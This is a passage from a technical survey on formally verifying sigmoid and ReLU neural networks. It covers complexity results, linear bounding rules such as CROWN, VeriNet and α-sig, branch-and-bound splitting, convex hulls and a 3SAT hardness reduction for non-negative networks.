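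The translation is exact, but the computation that follows is not, because Verisig passes the hybrid system to Flow\*, a tool that encloses the solutions of differential equations in slightly larger sets.

In one experiment, a sigmoid network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons controlled a weak car that must first roll up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove that the car reaches the top with a reward of at least 90 from any starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They divided this range into 13 parts and proved the property for 12, taking 8 to 24 minutes for each. The property fails in the remaining part, from −0.6 to −0.59, where they found that a car starting at −0.6 earned a reward of only 88.

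In another experiment, a tanh network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons controlled a model of a quadrotor. Verisig proved that, from every starting position in the set, the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path, close enough to avoid the obstacles. The set was divided into 16 parts, and the proof for each part took between 11 and 59 minutes.

Ivanov and colleagues also compared Verisig with mixed-integer programming on networks with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer. To use a linear solver, they bounded each sigmoid with about 100 linear pieces. Each piece needed its own binary variable, whereas a ReLU needs only one in total. The solver was faster on small networks and on large ones with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly.

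Positive weights can make the whole apparatus unnecessary. The paper's worked example has two inputs, in [2, 3] and [1, 2], and computes

3σ(0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2)

Every weight is positive, so the output is lowest at the lower corner and highest at the upper corner. Its exact range runs from 8σ(0.9) ≈ 5.69 to 3σ(1.4) + 5σ(1.5) ≈ 6.49.

### What an error tolerance changes

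Most of the theoretical gap between sigmoids and ReLUs disappears if the verifier may make a small error. Suppose the exact question is whether a network's output reaches 0 somewhere in the box. With a tolerance δ > 0, the verifier instead checks whether the output reaches −δ. A "no" still proves that the output never reaches 0, but a "yes" may only mean that it comes within δ of 0.

According to Isac and colleagues, who draw on earlier work, this version is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. It is in NP because a counterexample can now serve as a certificate. If the output changes by at most L times the largest change in any input coordinate, rounding each coordinate to a grid with spacing δ/L changes the output by at most δ. With L = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, about 20 bits per coordinate are enough for a box of width 1. A certificate for a 784-pixel image then takes under 16,000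 bits, even though the grid contains an enormous number of possible images.

The tolerance does not remove the hardness either. If the equation σ(x) = ½ + x/5 only has to hold to within 0.001, its solutions with x ≥ 0 lie within about 0.02 of 0 or 1.776. The values representing true and false remain far apart, so the query still encodes the logic puzzle.

Ivanov and colleagues obtain a related guarantee, δ-decidability, by describing the network as a hybrid system. A problem is δ-decidable if an algorithm can decide it after relaxing every constraint by a small rational number δ. The tool dReach offers this guarantee, but they chose Flow\* for their experiments because it handles larger systems.

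Isac and colleagues also show that any combination of linear conditions on a network's outputs can become a question about one output. To test whether two quantities u and v are both at least 0, for example, they add the output

−ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−v)

This output is never positive, and it equals 0 exactly when both conditions hold. A satisfying input therefore lies on the threshold, so a query relaxed by a tolerance also accepts inputs that narrowly violate a condition.

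### Exact ties

Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, points out that even for a single input, it may be impossible to determine which of two network outputs is larger, because a computer cannot calculate certain sigmoidal functions precisely. By contrast, a ReLU network with rational weights and inputs has rational outputs, which a computer can compare exactly.

Comparing numbers exactly can be difficult even without exponentials. Schaefer and colleagues describe the problem of deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at least k. As of 2024, nobody had shown that this problem belongs to NP.

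For robustness on an input box, the only obstacle to an exact answer is equality, where the smallest margin is exactly zero. A verifier can alternate between two searches, one of which looks for a negative margin by trying more and more rational inputs and computing the margin at each with increasing precision. If any input has a negative margin, then by continuity a nearby rational input does too, so this search eventually finds one. Hankala and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for formulas that contain strict inequalities but no equality signs. They add that for e^x, the question of whether equality signs make the problem harder is equivalent to Tarski's problem.

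The other search divides the box into smaller boxes and bounds the margin on each with IBP. As the boxes shrink, the bounds approach the true values, so if the minimum margin is positive, this search eventually proves it. The verifier therefore stops with the correct answer unless the minimum margin is exactly zero.

Such a tie matters little for a certified bound. The minimum margin never increases as the radius ε grows, and it usually passes through zero at a single radius, so the verifier can decide every other radius. In a deployed network, rounding can also break or create a tie. Rounded arithmetic has only finitely many cases, but Isac and colleagues cite a result that verification is still PSPACE-hard for networks with low-precision integer arithmetic.

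In practice, the disadvantage of sigmoids is that verification takes more work as the margin shrinks. One split makes a ReLU neuron exactly linear on each side, whereas splitting a sigmoid's input interval only reduces the approximation error. Between two points on the sigmoid whose inputs are w apart, the straight line joining them differs from the curve by at most about 0.012w². On [−1, 1], an error of 0.0001 therefore requires about 20 linear pieces, and an error of 0.000001 requires about 200.

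## Bounding sigmoids with straight lines

Cutting every sigmoid into hundreds of linear pieces becomes too slow because the number of cases multiplies from layer to layer. Approximate verifiers therefore usually bound each sigmoid with one straight line above it and one below. Many pairs of lines are valid, and whether a proof succeeds can depend on which pair the verifier uses.

### Which lines are valid

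Suppose IBP or a similar method has shown that a neuron's input z stays between l and u. An upper line is valid if it never falls below the sigmoid on this interval, and a lower line is valid if it never rises above it. The natural candidate is the chord, the line that joins the two ends of the curve. Its slope is

k = (σ(u) − σ(l))/(u − l)

The sigmoid is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right, which gives three cases:

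- Convex part (u ≤ 0): the chord is a valid upper line, and every tangent is a valid lower line.
- Concave part (l ≥ 0): the chord is a valid lower line, and every tangent is a valid upper line.
- Crossing interval (l < 0 < u): the chord may be valid on one side or on neither.

Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, give a test for crossing intervals. The chord, with slope k, is a valid upper line exactly when k ≤ σ′(u), meaning the curve is at least as steep as the chord at the right end. By symmetry, it is a valid lower line exactly when k ≤ σ′(l). On [−4, 1], the chord has slope 0.143 and the curve has slope 0.197 at z = 1, so the chord is a valid upper line. On [−2, 2], the chord has slope 0.190 and the curve has slope 0.105 at both ends, so the chord cuts through the curve and both lines have to be tangents.

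A tangent at a point t > 0 lies above the whole concave part of the curve. It can cross the curve only on the convex part, and if it does, it is also below the curve at l. Checking its height at l is therefore enough to tell whether it is a valid upper bound. The steepest valid tangent passes through the curve's left end. No formula gives its point of contact, so Henriksen and Lomuscio approach it step by step from u. On [−2, 2], the contact point moves from 2 to 1.068, 0.920 and 0.917. Every tangent along the way is valid, so stopping early gives a looser bound that still holds.

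For a ReLU whose interval crosses zero, the chord is always the best upper line, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line. The chord and the two straight pieces of the ReLU form a triangle. The table compares how loose the bounds are for the two activations on symmetric intervals, measured as the vertical distance between parallel upper and lower lines divided by the neuron's output range. The lines are the steepest valid tangents for the sigmoid and lines of slope ½ for the ReLU.

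| Input interval | Sigmoid | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 2% | 50% |
| [−2, 2] | 7% | 50% |
| [−10, 10] | 48% | 50% |

On narrow intervals around zero, a sigmoid is much easier to approximate with straight lines than a ReLU. This advantage disappears on wide intervals and reverses on intervals on one side of zero, where a ReLU is exactly linear but a sigmoid is still curved.

### Passing the lines back through a layer

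As the verifier works backwards from the output, signs decide which line it substitutes. Suppose a neuron's value y lies between the lower line az + b and the upper line a′z + b′, and y has coefficient A in the current lower bound on the margin. If A is positive, A·y is at least A(az + b). If A is negative, multiplying by A reverses the inequalities, so the verifier needs the upper line instead. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, combine both cases. With A⁺ for the positive part of A and A⁻ for the negative part,

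new coefficient of z = A⁺a + A⁻a′

added constant = A⁺b + A⁻b′

Repeating this for every layer gives a linear function of the input with coefficients A₀. The minimum of this function over a box with centre x₀ and radius ε is its value at x₀, minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A₀.

In a deep network, A sums the contributions of every path from the neuron to the output. The sign of A determines which line the bound uses, so it may use a neuron's lower line even when the neuron has a negative outgoing weight. If all later weights are non-negative, a lower bound on a class score uses only lower lines. Bounding a margin can still require both upper and lower lines, because a margin is one score minus another.

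### Rules for choosing the lines

The original CROWN bounds the sigmoid on a crossing interval with the upper tangent that passes through the left end of the curve and the lower tangent that passes through the right end. VeriNet, Henriksen and Lomuscio's tool, minimises the area between the line and the curve. The area under a straight line equals the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint. No valid upper line can be lower than the curve there, so the tangent at the midpoint gives the smallest area whenever it is valid. Otherwise, VeriNet uses the chord if that is valid and the same tangent as CROWN if it is not.

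DeepCert, a tool by Wu and Zhang, uses the chord on one side where the chord is a valid bound, and the tangent parallel to the chord on the other. NeWise, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, uses tangents at the ends of the interval, so its upper line is exact at u and its lower line is exact at l. Where the chord is a valid bound, NeWise uses it instead of the tangent, since it is also exact at that end.

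The four rules give quite different upper lines on [−1, 4]:

| Rule | Tangent at | Height at −1 | Height at 1.5 | Height at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 0.49 | 0.269 | 0.858 | 1.447 |
| VeriNet | 1.5 | 0.445 | 0.818 | 1.190 |
| DeepCert | 1.57 | 0.461 | 0.818 | 1.174 |
| NeWise | 4 | 0.894 | 0.938 | 0.982 |
| The sigmoid itself | | 0.269 | 0.818 | 0.982 |

CROWN's line is exact at the left end of the interval, VeriNet's at the midpoint and NeWise's at the right end. None is best everywhere, and the weights around the neuron determine which part of the interval matters.

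### A network with two neurons

Zhang and colleagues show how much this can matter on a tiny network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. Their published lines and ranges correspond to the margin

7σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂)

Both neurons have inputs between −2 and 2. The least-area lines are 0.204z + 0.527 above and 0.204z + 0.472 below. For a lower bound on the margin, the first neuron has coefficient 7 and uses its lower line, while the second has coefficient −1 and uses its upper line:

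7(0.204(x₁ + x₂) + 0.472) − (0.204(x₁ − x₂) + 0.527) = 1.224x₁ + 1.632x₂ + 2.777

The minimum over the box is 2.777 − 1.224 − 1.632 = −0.079, so the proof fails. Other methods give these ranges:

| Method | Range of the margin | Proves robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Least-area lines | [−0.079, 6.073] | no |
| IBP | [−0.046, 6.046] | no |
| Tangents at the ends | [0.177, 5.817] | yes |
| Optimised lines | [0.307, 5.693] | yes |
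| True range | [0.334, 5.666] | |

The published ranges for fixed lines come from rounded coefficients. With more digits, the tangents at the ends give about [0.164, 5.836], which still proves robustness. The least-area lines do slightly worse here than IBP, even though they are much closer to the curve than IBP's two constants.

This happens because the lower bound reaches its minimum at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where the first neuron's input is −2 and the second's is 0, so each line's height matters only at that input. For the first neuron, the tangent at the end is exact at −2. For the second, the least-area line is better because its height at 0 is 0.527, compared with 0.671 for the tangent at the end. Combining these two lines, which a rule that treats both neurons alike cannot do, gives 7 × 0.119 − 0.527 ≈ 0.307, the optimised result.

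The margin rises with both inputs even though one of its weights is negative, because the first neuron contributes a slope of at least 7 × 0.105 = 0.735 and the second subtracts at most 0.25. Evaluating the network at the lowest and highest corners of the box would therefore give the exact range, but a verifier that bounds each neuron separately does not detect this.

For networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues find the best lines by gradient descent. With more layers, the lines chosen in one layer change the input intervals of the next, and the search becomes a non-convex problem for which they know of no efficient algorithm.

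### Twenty networks without a clear winner

Zhang and colleagues also compared VeriNet, DeepCert and a third tool, RobustVerifier, on 20 sigmoid networks. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and have between 160 and 17,110 neurons. For each network, the researchers averaged the certified bounds over 100 randomly chosen images.

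VeriNet had the largest average on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other 7. Neither consistently won on one type of network or one dataset:

| Network | DeepCert | VeriNet | RobustVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 50 neurons | 0.0076 | 0.0077 | 0.0065 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 neurons | 0.0778 | 0.0776 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST, 8-layer convolutional | 0.0878 | 0.0882 | 0.0685 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 0.0038 | 0.0037 | 0.0033 |
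| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 0.0224 | 0.0223 | 0.0212 |

The two best rules give similar average results, never differing by more than 3%. RobustVerifier came last on every network, by as much as 22%, so a poor rule can make results much worse.

To find out why the ranking changed, Zhang and colleagues tracked the interval of every neuron through two networks, one where VeriNet certified the larger bound and one where DeepCert did. In both, the tool with the larger bound had mostly narrower intervals by the later layers. This led them to the tangents at the ends, which keep a single neuron's output range exact. They prove that these tangents are the best choice for non-negative networks.

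### Lines that adapt to the network

Instead of fixing a rule in advance, a verifier can tune the lines to the network and property at hand. In *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024) do this with a method called α-sig. It describes each tangent by its slope α alone. Since σ′(z) = α has two solutions, t and −t, the height of the line at z = 0 follows directly:

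t = arcosh(1/(2α) − 1)

upper line: αz + σ(t) − αt

lower line: αz + σ(−t) + αt

For α = 0.2, t is about 0.962, and the lines are 0.2z + 0.531 and 0.2z + 0.469. On [−2, 2], valid slopes run from 0.105, the slope of the tangents at the ends, to 0.204, the slope of the least-area lines from the two-neuron example. α-sig can use any slope in this range for each neuron.

The method computes the allowed range of slopes for every neuron, then improves all slopes together by gradient ascent on the final lower bound. After each step, it moves any slope that has left its range back to the nearest limit. It also recomputes the sign of every neuron's coefficient, because changing the slopes in later layers can flip a sign in an earlier layer and change which line is used for that neuron. Every set of slopes within the limits gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

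Chevalier and colleagues compared α-sig with α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that also tunes its lines by gradient ascent, on random networks with four hidden layers. In one experiment, all the networks had large weights. With at least 50 neurons per layer, α-sig gave the tighter bound in all 20 cases, but only by 0.09% to 1.26%. In a second experiment, they made the weights progressively smaller, and α-sig's bounds on the smallest networks were up to 32% looser.

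They attribute these losses to the input intervals, which α-sig took from plain IBP and α-CROWN computed more tightly. Knowing the interval accurately can thus matter more than choosing the best line on it. Computing tighter intervals takes longer, which probably explains part of the difference in speed. With 5 neurons per layer, α-sig took 0.10 seconds and α-CROWN took 37.4 seconds. With 1,000 neurons per layer, α-sig took 10 seconds and α-CROWN took 83 seconds.

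### Splitting a smooth curve

When the best lines are still too loose, a verifier can split a neuron's input interval and choose new lines on each part. The only sensible place to split a ReLU's interval is at zero. For a sigmoid, VeriNet splits the interval at the input where the output is halfway between its values at the two ends.

In the two-neuron example, splitting lets the least-area lines prove the property in three cases. VeriNet's rule first splits the first neuron's input interval at 0. If the input is at least 0, the margin is at least 2.56. If it is at most 0, the lower bound on the margin improves only to −0.021, so the rule splits that part again at −0.80. The two new parts have lower bounds of 0.19 and 1.36.

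Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that VeriNet always settles a safe ReLU network with N neurons after at most 2^N branches. For sigmoid and tanh networks, they prove only that a "safe" verdict is correct. Splitting still converges in principle for sigmoids, as dividing the input box does, provided the verifier also uses the limits each split places on the inputs. Halving every interval reduces the error of good lines to about a quarter, so repeated halving eventually brings the error below any positive minimum margin. The number of branches is finite for each such margin, but no single limit holds for all of them.

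Shi and colleagues turned this idea into GenBaB, an extension of α,β-CROWN that can split any non-linear function. Before verification, GenBaB goes through possible input intervals in steps of 0.01, finds the split that leaves the least total area between the bounding lines on the two parts, and stores the results in a lookup table. For a sigmoid, this takes 49 seconds and is done once per network.

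GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split. Recomputing the whole bound for every candidate would take too long, so it stores linear bounds on each neuron's input in terms of the network's input. It uses these to estimate how much each split would improve the final bound.

The test used CIFAR-10 images, a radius of 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per task. For each network, Shi and colleagues kept 100 tasks that plain CROWN could not prove and an attack could not refute. The numbers of tasks proved were:

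| Network | No splitting | Basic splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 neurons | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 500 neurons | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 neurons | 43 | 44 | 64 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 neurons | 39 | 41 | 50 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 neurons | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 neurons | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Basic splitting chooses neurons with an older method adapted from ReLU networks and always splits in the middle. Nearly all of the gain over basic splitting comes from choosing better neurons. Optimising the split points adds at most one task per network, so the middle is usually good enough for S-shaped activations.

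Splitting helps less when the initial bounds are very loose. On an MNIST sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons, trained without regard to robustness, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of 100 tasks both with and without splitting.

### Enclosing a neuron together with its inputs

All of these methods treat a sigmoid as a function of one number z, although z is a weighted sum of many inputs. Bounding the sigmoid and the weighted sum together allows a tighter enclosure. In *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, Carrasco and Muñoz (2024) derive the convex hull of a neuron, which is the smallest convex region that contains every pair of an input x and its output σ(w·x + b) when x lies in a box.

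Take their example σ(10x₁ + 5x₂ − 10), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Here z runs from −10 to 5. The lowest concave curve above the sigmoid on this interval rises in a straight line from −10 to about 2.44, which they call the tie point, and then follows the sigmoid. A verifier that looks only at z has to allow every output up to this curve:

| Input | z | True output | Highest output allowed using z alone | Highest output in the hull |
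|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −5 | 0.007 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.5 |

The hull is exact at both points because they are corners of the box, and a corner such as (0, 1) is not an average of other points in the box. The value z = −5, in contrast, is an average of other values between −10 and 5.

To find the highest output in the hull for a general input x, Carrasco and Muñoz first shift and rescale the inputs so that each lies between 0 and 1 and has a positive weight. The calculation then has three cases:

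1. If z is at or above the tie point, the bound is the sigmoid itself.
2. Otherwise, scale x up until its largest coordinate equals 1. If z at this new point is at or above the tie point, the bound at x is the straight line from the one-dimensional case.
3. If z at the new point is still below the tie point, fix that coordinate at 1 and solve the same problem with one input fewer. The bound at x then lies on the straight line between the bound at the new point and the neuron's output at x = 0.

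A neuron with n inputs needs at most n of these one-dimensional calculations. A mirrored version gives the lower side of the hull.

Negative weights cause no difficulty for a single neuron, because replacing an input x by 1 − x reverses the sign of its weight. The hull of a neuron with mixed signs is therefore a reflection of the hull of one with positive weights. Signs matter when several neurons share an input, because a substitution that makes one neuron's weight positive may make another's negative.

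Earlier researchers derived the corresponding hull for ReLU. Its faces are flat, and although there may be exponentially many, a polynomial-time algorithm can find one that a given point violates. The sigmoid's hull is partly curved, and the neuron's values at the corners of the box no longer determine it.

The two activations also differ under polynomial constraints. In *Sparse polynomial optimisation for neural network verification*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023) describe a ReLU with input z and output y exactly by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. They can only enclose a sigmoid's curve, and they use two wedge-shaped regions, one fitted to each half, because a single wedge would be very loose. The second wedge doubles the number of these inequality constraints, so the optimisation takes more computation.

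### Comparing sigmoids with ReLUs in practice

Results from the annual verification contest do not isolate the effect of the activation function. Kaulen and colleagues list 25 benchmarks for 2025, and only four contain sigmoids. All four also contain ReLUs, and they cover tasks as different as database indexing, object detection, power grids and distorted images of digits. A tool's score on them depends on the architecture and the property being verified as much as on the activation.

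The power-grid benchmark allows a narrower comparison, because Shi and colleagues switched splitting on and off for different functions. Its networks combine ReLUs with sigmoids, sines and products. An attack refuted one of the 23 tasks. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN proved 16 of the other 22. Splitting only the ReLUs, with neurons chosen by GenBaB's method, raised this to 21, and splitting every kind of non-linear function raised it to 22, so the smooth functions accounted for little of the difficulty that remained without splitting.

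Results for pure sigmoid networks depend heavily on the version of the verifier. Before GenBaB, α,β-CROWN could split ReLUs but not sigmoids. GenBaB raised the number of proofs from 28 to 58 on the same sigmoid network with four layers of 100 neurons. Anyone using the older version for a comparison would have attributed 30 failures to the sigmoid that better software could avoid.

Errors in the tools can also distort a comparison. An extension of the verifier Marabou reportedly proved 96 of 100 tasks on the nine-layer MNIST network. Shi and colleagues point out that an attack had already shown that at most 92 tasks were provable, so at least four of those proofs must be wrong.

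Training also complicates comparisons between activations. On MNIST networks with six layers of 100 neurons, GenBaB proved 71 of 100 tasks for a sigmoid network at a radius of 0.015, but only 65 for a tanh network at the much smaller radius of 0.006. Because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, the two curves have the same shape, and any tanh network can be turned into a sigmoid network that computes the same function by rescaling its weights and shifting its biases. The difference in results must therefore come from the weights that training produced.

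A fair comparison of sigmoid and ReLU would use the same architecture, training method, images and radius, and a verifier that splits both activations well. Shi and colleagues came close to this for sigmoid and tanh, but they selected hard tasks separately for each network and included no matching ReLU network. The clearest disadvantage of sigmoid is therefore theoretical. PyRAT, which placed third in the 2025 contest, supports both activations, but its developers promise a definite answer, given enough time, only for ReLU networks.

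## Non-negative networks: what two evaluations settle and what stays hard

When all weights are non-negative, two runs of the network give the exact range of a single score over an input box, with either sigmoids or ReLUs, so the choice of bounding lines does not matter for finding that range. This method fails when a property compares two scores or when the allowed inputs do not form a box. Exact verification is NP-hard again in both cases.

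### The range of one score

Take a network with one output, weights of at least zero and activations that never decrease. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026), which uses such networks as safety certificates for control systems, gives these conditions as sufficient for monotonicity. To see why, compare two inputs x and x′ with x ≤ x′ in every coordinate. In one layer, their weighted sums differ by

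(Wx′ + b) − (Wx + b) = W(x′ − x)

Every entry on the right is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so it is at least zero. The biases cancel, so their signs do not matter. Because the activation preserves the order, the same argument applies to the next layer.

Let l and u be the lower and upper corners of a box, and F the score. Every x in the box satisfies l ≤ x ≤ u, so

F(l) ≤ F(x) ≤ F(u)

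Both corners belong to the box, so F(l) is the true minimum and F(u) the true maximum. With continuous activations, the score also takes every value in between. The proof does not use the curvature of the sigmoid.

IBP returns the same range. For a layer whose input intervals have centres c and radii r, its lower bound on the weighted sums is Wc + b − |W|r. When W is non-negative, |W| = W, so this bound equals W(c − r) + b, the weighted sums at the lower ends of the intervals. IBP's lower and upper bounds on each neuron are therefore the neuron's values at the lower and upper corners.

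For a classifier that accepts an input when F is at least a threshold t, bisection now finds the true robustness radius. For example, let F = 2σ(x₁ + 2x₂) + σ(3x₁) and t = 2, with a box of radius ε around (1, 1). The score at the lower corner (1 − ε, 1 − ε) is 3σ(3 − 3ε), which is at least 2 up to ε = 1 − (ln 2)/3 ≈ 0.769. Beyond that radius, the corner is a counterexample.

The result can still hold with rounding. Rounding to the nearest representable number never reverses the order of two numbers, so rounded addition and rounded multiplication by a non-negative weight are also non-decreasing. If the deployed program always adds terms in the same order and its sigmoid routine is non-decreasing, running it at the two corners gives its output range, barring overflow.

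### Inputs that act downwards

A lender's score may rise with income and fall with debt. Suppose every first-layer weight on debt is zero or negative and all other weights are non-negative. Replacing debt with its negative makes the network non-negative. The score is lowest where income is lowest and debt is highest. IBP remains exact because every first-layer neuron reaches its lower bound at that same point.

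*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes a more general test that uses only the signs of the weights. If the product of the weights along every path from an input to the output is positive, the output never falls when that input rises. For a two-layer ReLU network, the paper also suggests checking whether every entry of W₂W₁ is non-negative. That is not enough, because each entry sums several paths and a positive path can outweigh a negative one. For ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x), the entry is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, yet the function falls from 0.5 at x = −1 to 0 at x = 0.

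A monotone network can still have negative paths, as many of the networks trained in that paper do. The two corners still give the exact range, but IBP may not. The earlier network for max(x₁, x₂), which computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), has the range [0, 1] on the box [0, 1]², but IBP returns [0, 2].

Without non-negative weights, using the corners requires a proof that the network is monotone, which can be as difficult as verification itself. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) reduces a hard feasibility problem to this monotonicity check. The reduction builds a network that is constantly zero, and therefore monotone, when the problem has no solution.

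### Activations that dip

The theorem does not hold for GELU and SiLU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, because they are not monotone. As z increases, SiLU, defined as z·σ(z), falls to about −0.278 at z ≈ −1.278 and then rises. GELU similarly dips to about −0.170 near z = −0.75.

Evaluating a single SiLU neuron at the endpoints of [−3, 0] gives −0.142 and 0, but its true minimum on that interval is −0.278. A verifier that used only the endpoint values as bounds would wrongly report that the output never drops below −0.2. This error makes a "safe" verdict unreliable, which a loose bound does not.

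A verifier can repair IBP by including the activation's minimum whenever it lies inside a neuron's input interval. The bounds are then valid but no longer exact. For SiLU(x) + SiLU(x + 2) on [−4, 0], each neuron reaches its minimum at a different x. Repaired IBP adds the two minima and gets a lower bound of −0.557, although the sum never falls below about −0.412.

### Exact ties at a corner

For a ReLU network with rational weights, a computer can compare F(l) exactly with the threshold. For a sigmoid network, it can only compute an interval containing F(l) and increase the precision until the interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold. This works in every case except when F(l) exactly equals the threshold.

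Suppose the score is σ(x₁) + σ(x₂), the threshold is 1 and the lower corner is (−1, 1). Since σ(−1) + σ(1) = 1, the score at that corner equals the threshold, and computing it to more digits will never separate the two.

For one hidden layer, algebra can also settle the tie. If the weights, biases, threshold and corner are rational, the weighted sums are all integer multiples of 1/q for some whole number q. With T = e^(1/q), multiplying out the denominators turns the tie into a polynomial equation in T with rational coefficients. By Hermite's theorem, e solves no such equation unless all the coefficients are zero, and the same follows for T because T^q = e. A computer can check the coefficients, though the polynomial may have a very high degree. In deeper networks, numbers such as e^e appear, and recognising every tie again depends on Schanuel's conjecture.

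Ties are the only obstacle for non-negative networks, as they were for mixed-sign sigmoid networks on a box. But a verifier has to compute only one number for a non-negative network, while it may have to search a huge number of smaller boxes for a mixed-sign one.

### Comparing two scores

The robustness of a classifier usually depends on the difference between two scores. Take two classes with

y₁ = σ(x) + 0.1 and y₂ = σ(x)

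on [−1, 1]. Class 1 always wins by 0.1. The corners give exact ranges for both scores, [0.369, 0.831] for y₁ and [0.269, 0.731] for y₂, but the ranges overlap. The lowest y₁ minus the highest y₂ is −0.362, so a check based on separate ranges fails. Around x = 0, it certifies a radius of only about 0.20, whereas the classification never changes at any radius.

Both ranges are correct, but y₁ is lowest at x = −1 and y₂ is highest at x = 1. Subtracting the last layer's weights before bounding helps only if both scores depend on the same hidden neuron.

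Bounds on softmax-like weights have the same weakness. *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* bounds quantities of the form e^(Nᵢ)/Σⱼ e^(Nⱼ), where each Nⱼ is a network's output. Its lower bound combines the lowest value of e^(Nᵢ) with the highest values of the other exponentials, though these values may not all occur at the same input.

Checking the winning class at both corners is no substitute, because it can give a false proof. On [0, 2], let

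A = 0.5 + 2·ReLU(x − 1) and B = ReLU(x)

A scores higher than B at x = 0 (0.5 to 0) and x = 2 (2.5 to 2), but B scores higher at x = 1 (1 to 0.5). All the weights are non-negative, yet A's score minus B's first falls and then rises.

The corner check works when the classes are ordered and raising the inputs never lowers the predicted class. In *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021) prove that if such a classifier predicts the same class at both corners, it predicts that class throughout the box. School grades assigned by cutoffs on one overall mark meet this condition, but a classifier that picks the class with the highest score generally does not, even if every score increases with the inputs.

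### A logic puzzle with non-negative weights

No efficient method can compare two scores exactly in every case unless P = NP. The earlier reduction from 3SAT does not work for non-negative networks, but a version with two inputs per Boolean variable does. These inputs, xᵢ and zᵢ, both lie between 0 and 1, and zᵢ stands for "not xᵢ". Sälzer and Lange also use a second input for each negation in their proof for weights −c, 0 and d, but they link the two inputs with an extra output condition and use negative weights.

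For n variables, the two scores are

A = Σᵢ [ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) + ReLU(2zᵢ − 1)]

B = n + 3·Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ + zᵢ − 1) + 3·Σⱼ ReLU(āⱼ + b̄ⱼ + c̄ⱼ − 2)

where āⱼ, b̄ⱼ and c̄ⱼ are the inputs that stand for the negations of the three literals in clause j. For the clause "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃", they are z₁, x₂ and z₃. All weights are 1, 2, 3 or 0, and only biases are negative.

Suppose first that the formula has a solution. We set xᵢ = 1 and zᵢ = 0 for each true variable, and the reverse for each false one. Each pair adds 1 to A, so A = n. The sums xᵢ + zᵢ − 1 are all zero. Each clause has at least one true literal, so at most two of its negated literals equal 1 and its ReLU outputs zero. So B = n too, and A reaches B.

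For the converse, share out the constant n in B as 1 per pair. Leaving the clause terms aside, each pair makes this contribution to B − A:

| Position of x and z | Contribution to B − A |
|---|---|
| both at most ½ | 1 |
| x above ½, z at most ½ | 2(1 − x) + 3·ReLU(x + z − 1) |
| both above ½ | 1 + (x + z − 1) |

The case with z above ½ and x at most ½ mirrors the middle row. No contribution is negative, and a contribution is zero only when one of x and z is 1 and the other is 0. The clause terms are also never negative. So A never exceeds B, and it equals B only when every pair encodes a truth value and every clause has a true literal. A therefore equals B at some point in the box exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

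The proof does not depend on detecting a tie. If the formula is unsatisfiable, B − A is at least 1 everywhere. A pair in the first or last row contributes 1 by itself. Otherwise, each pair has one input above ½, which defines an assignment, and this assignment makes some clause false. The inputs for its three negated literals are then 1 − e₁, 1 − e₂ and 1 − e₃. With E = e₁ + e₂ + e₃, the three pairs and the clause together contribute at least

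2E + 3·ReLU(1 − E) ≥ 2

Lowering the constant in B from n to n − ½ gives a minimum margin of −½ for satisfiable formulas and at least ½ for unsatisfiable ones. Therefore, even estimating the minimum margin to within 0.4 is NP-hard.

The earlier formula with four variables and three clauses gives a network with 15 hidden neurons. With the lowered constant, B scores higher than A at the lower corner (3.5 to 0) and at the upper corner (24.5 to 8). At the input that encodes the solution (1, 1, 0, 1), A scores higher than B (4 to 3.5).

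Sigmoids do not avoid the difficulty. On the range needed here, K steep sigmoids can imitate one ReLU:

ReLU(s) ≈ (1/K)·Σₖ σ(4K(s − tₖ)), with tₖ = (k − ½)/K for k = 1, …, K

This is a smoothed staircase with K small steps, non-negative weights and an error below 2/K. With n variables and m clauses, setting K = 20n + 12m + 1 keeps the total error in the margin below ½, so the sign of the minimum margin still shows whether the formula has a solution. Comparing two scores is therefore NP-hard for non-negative networks of either kind with a single hidden layer.

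### A geometric relative

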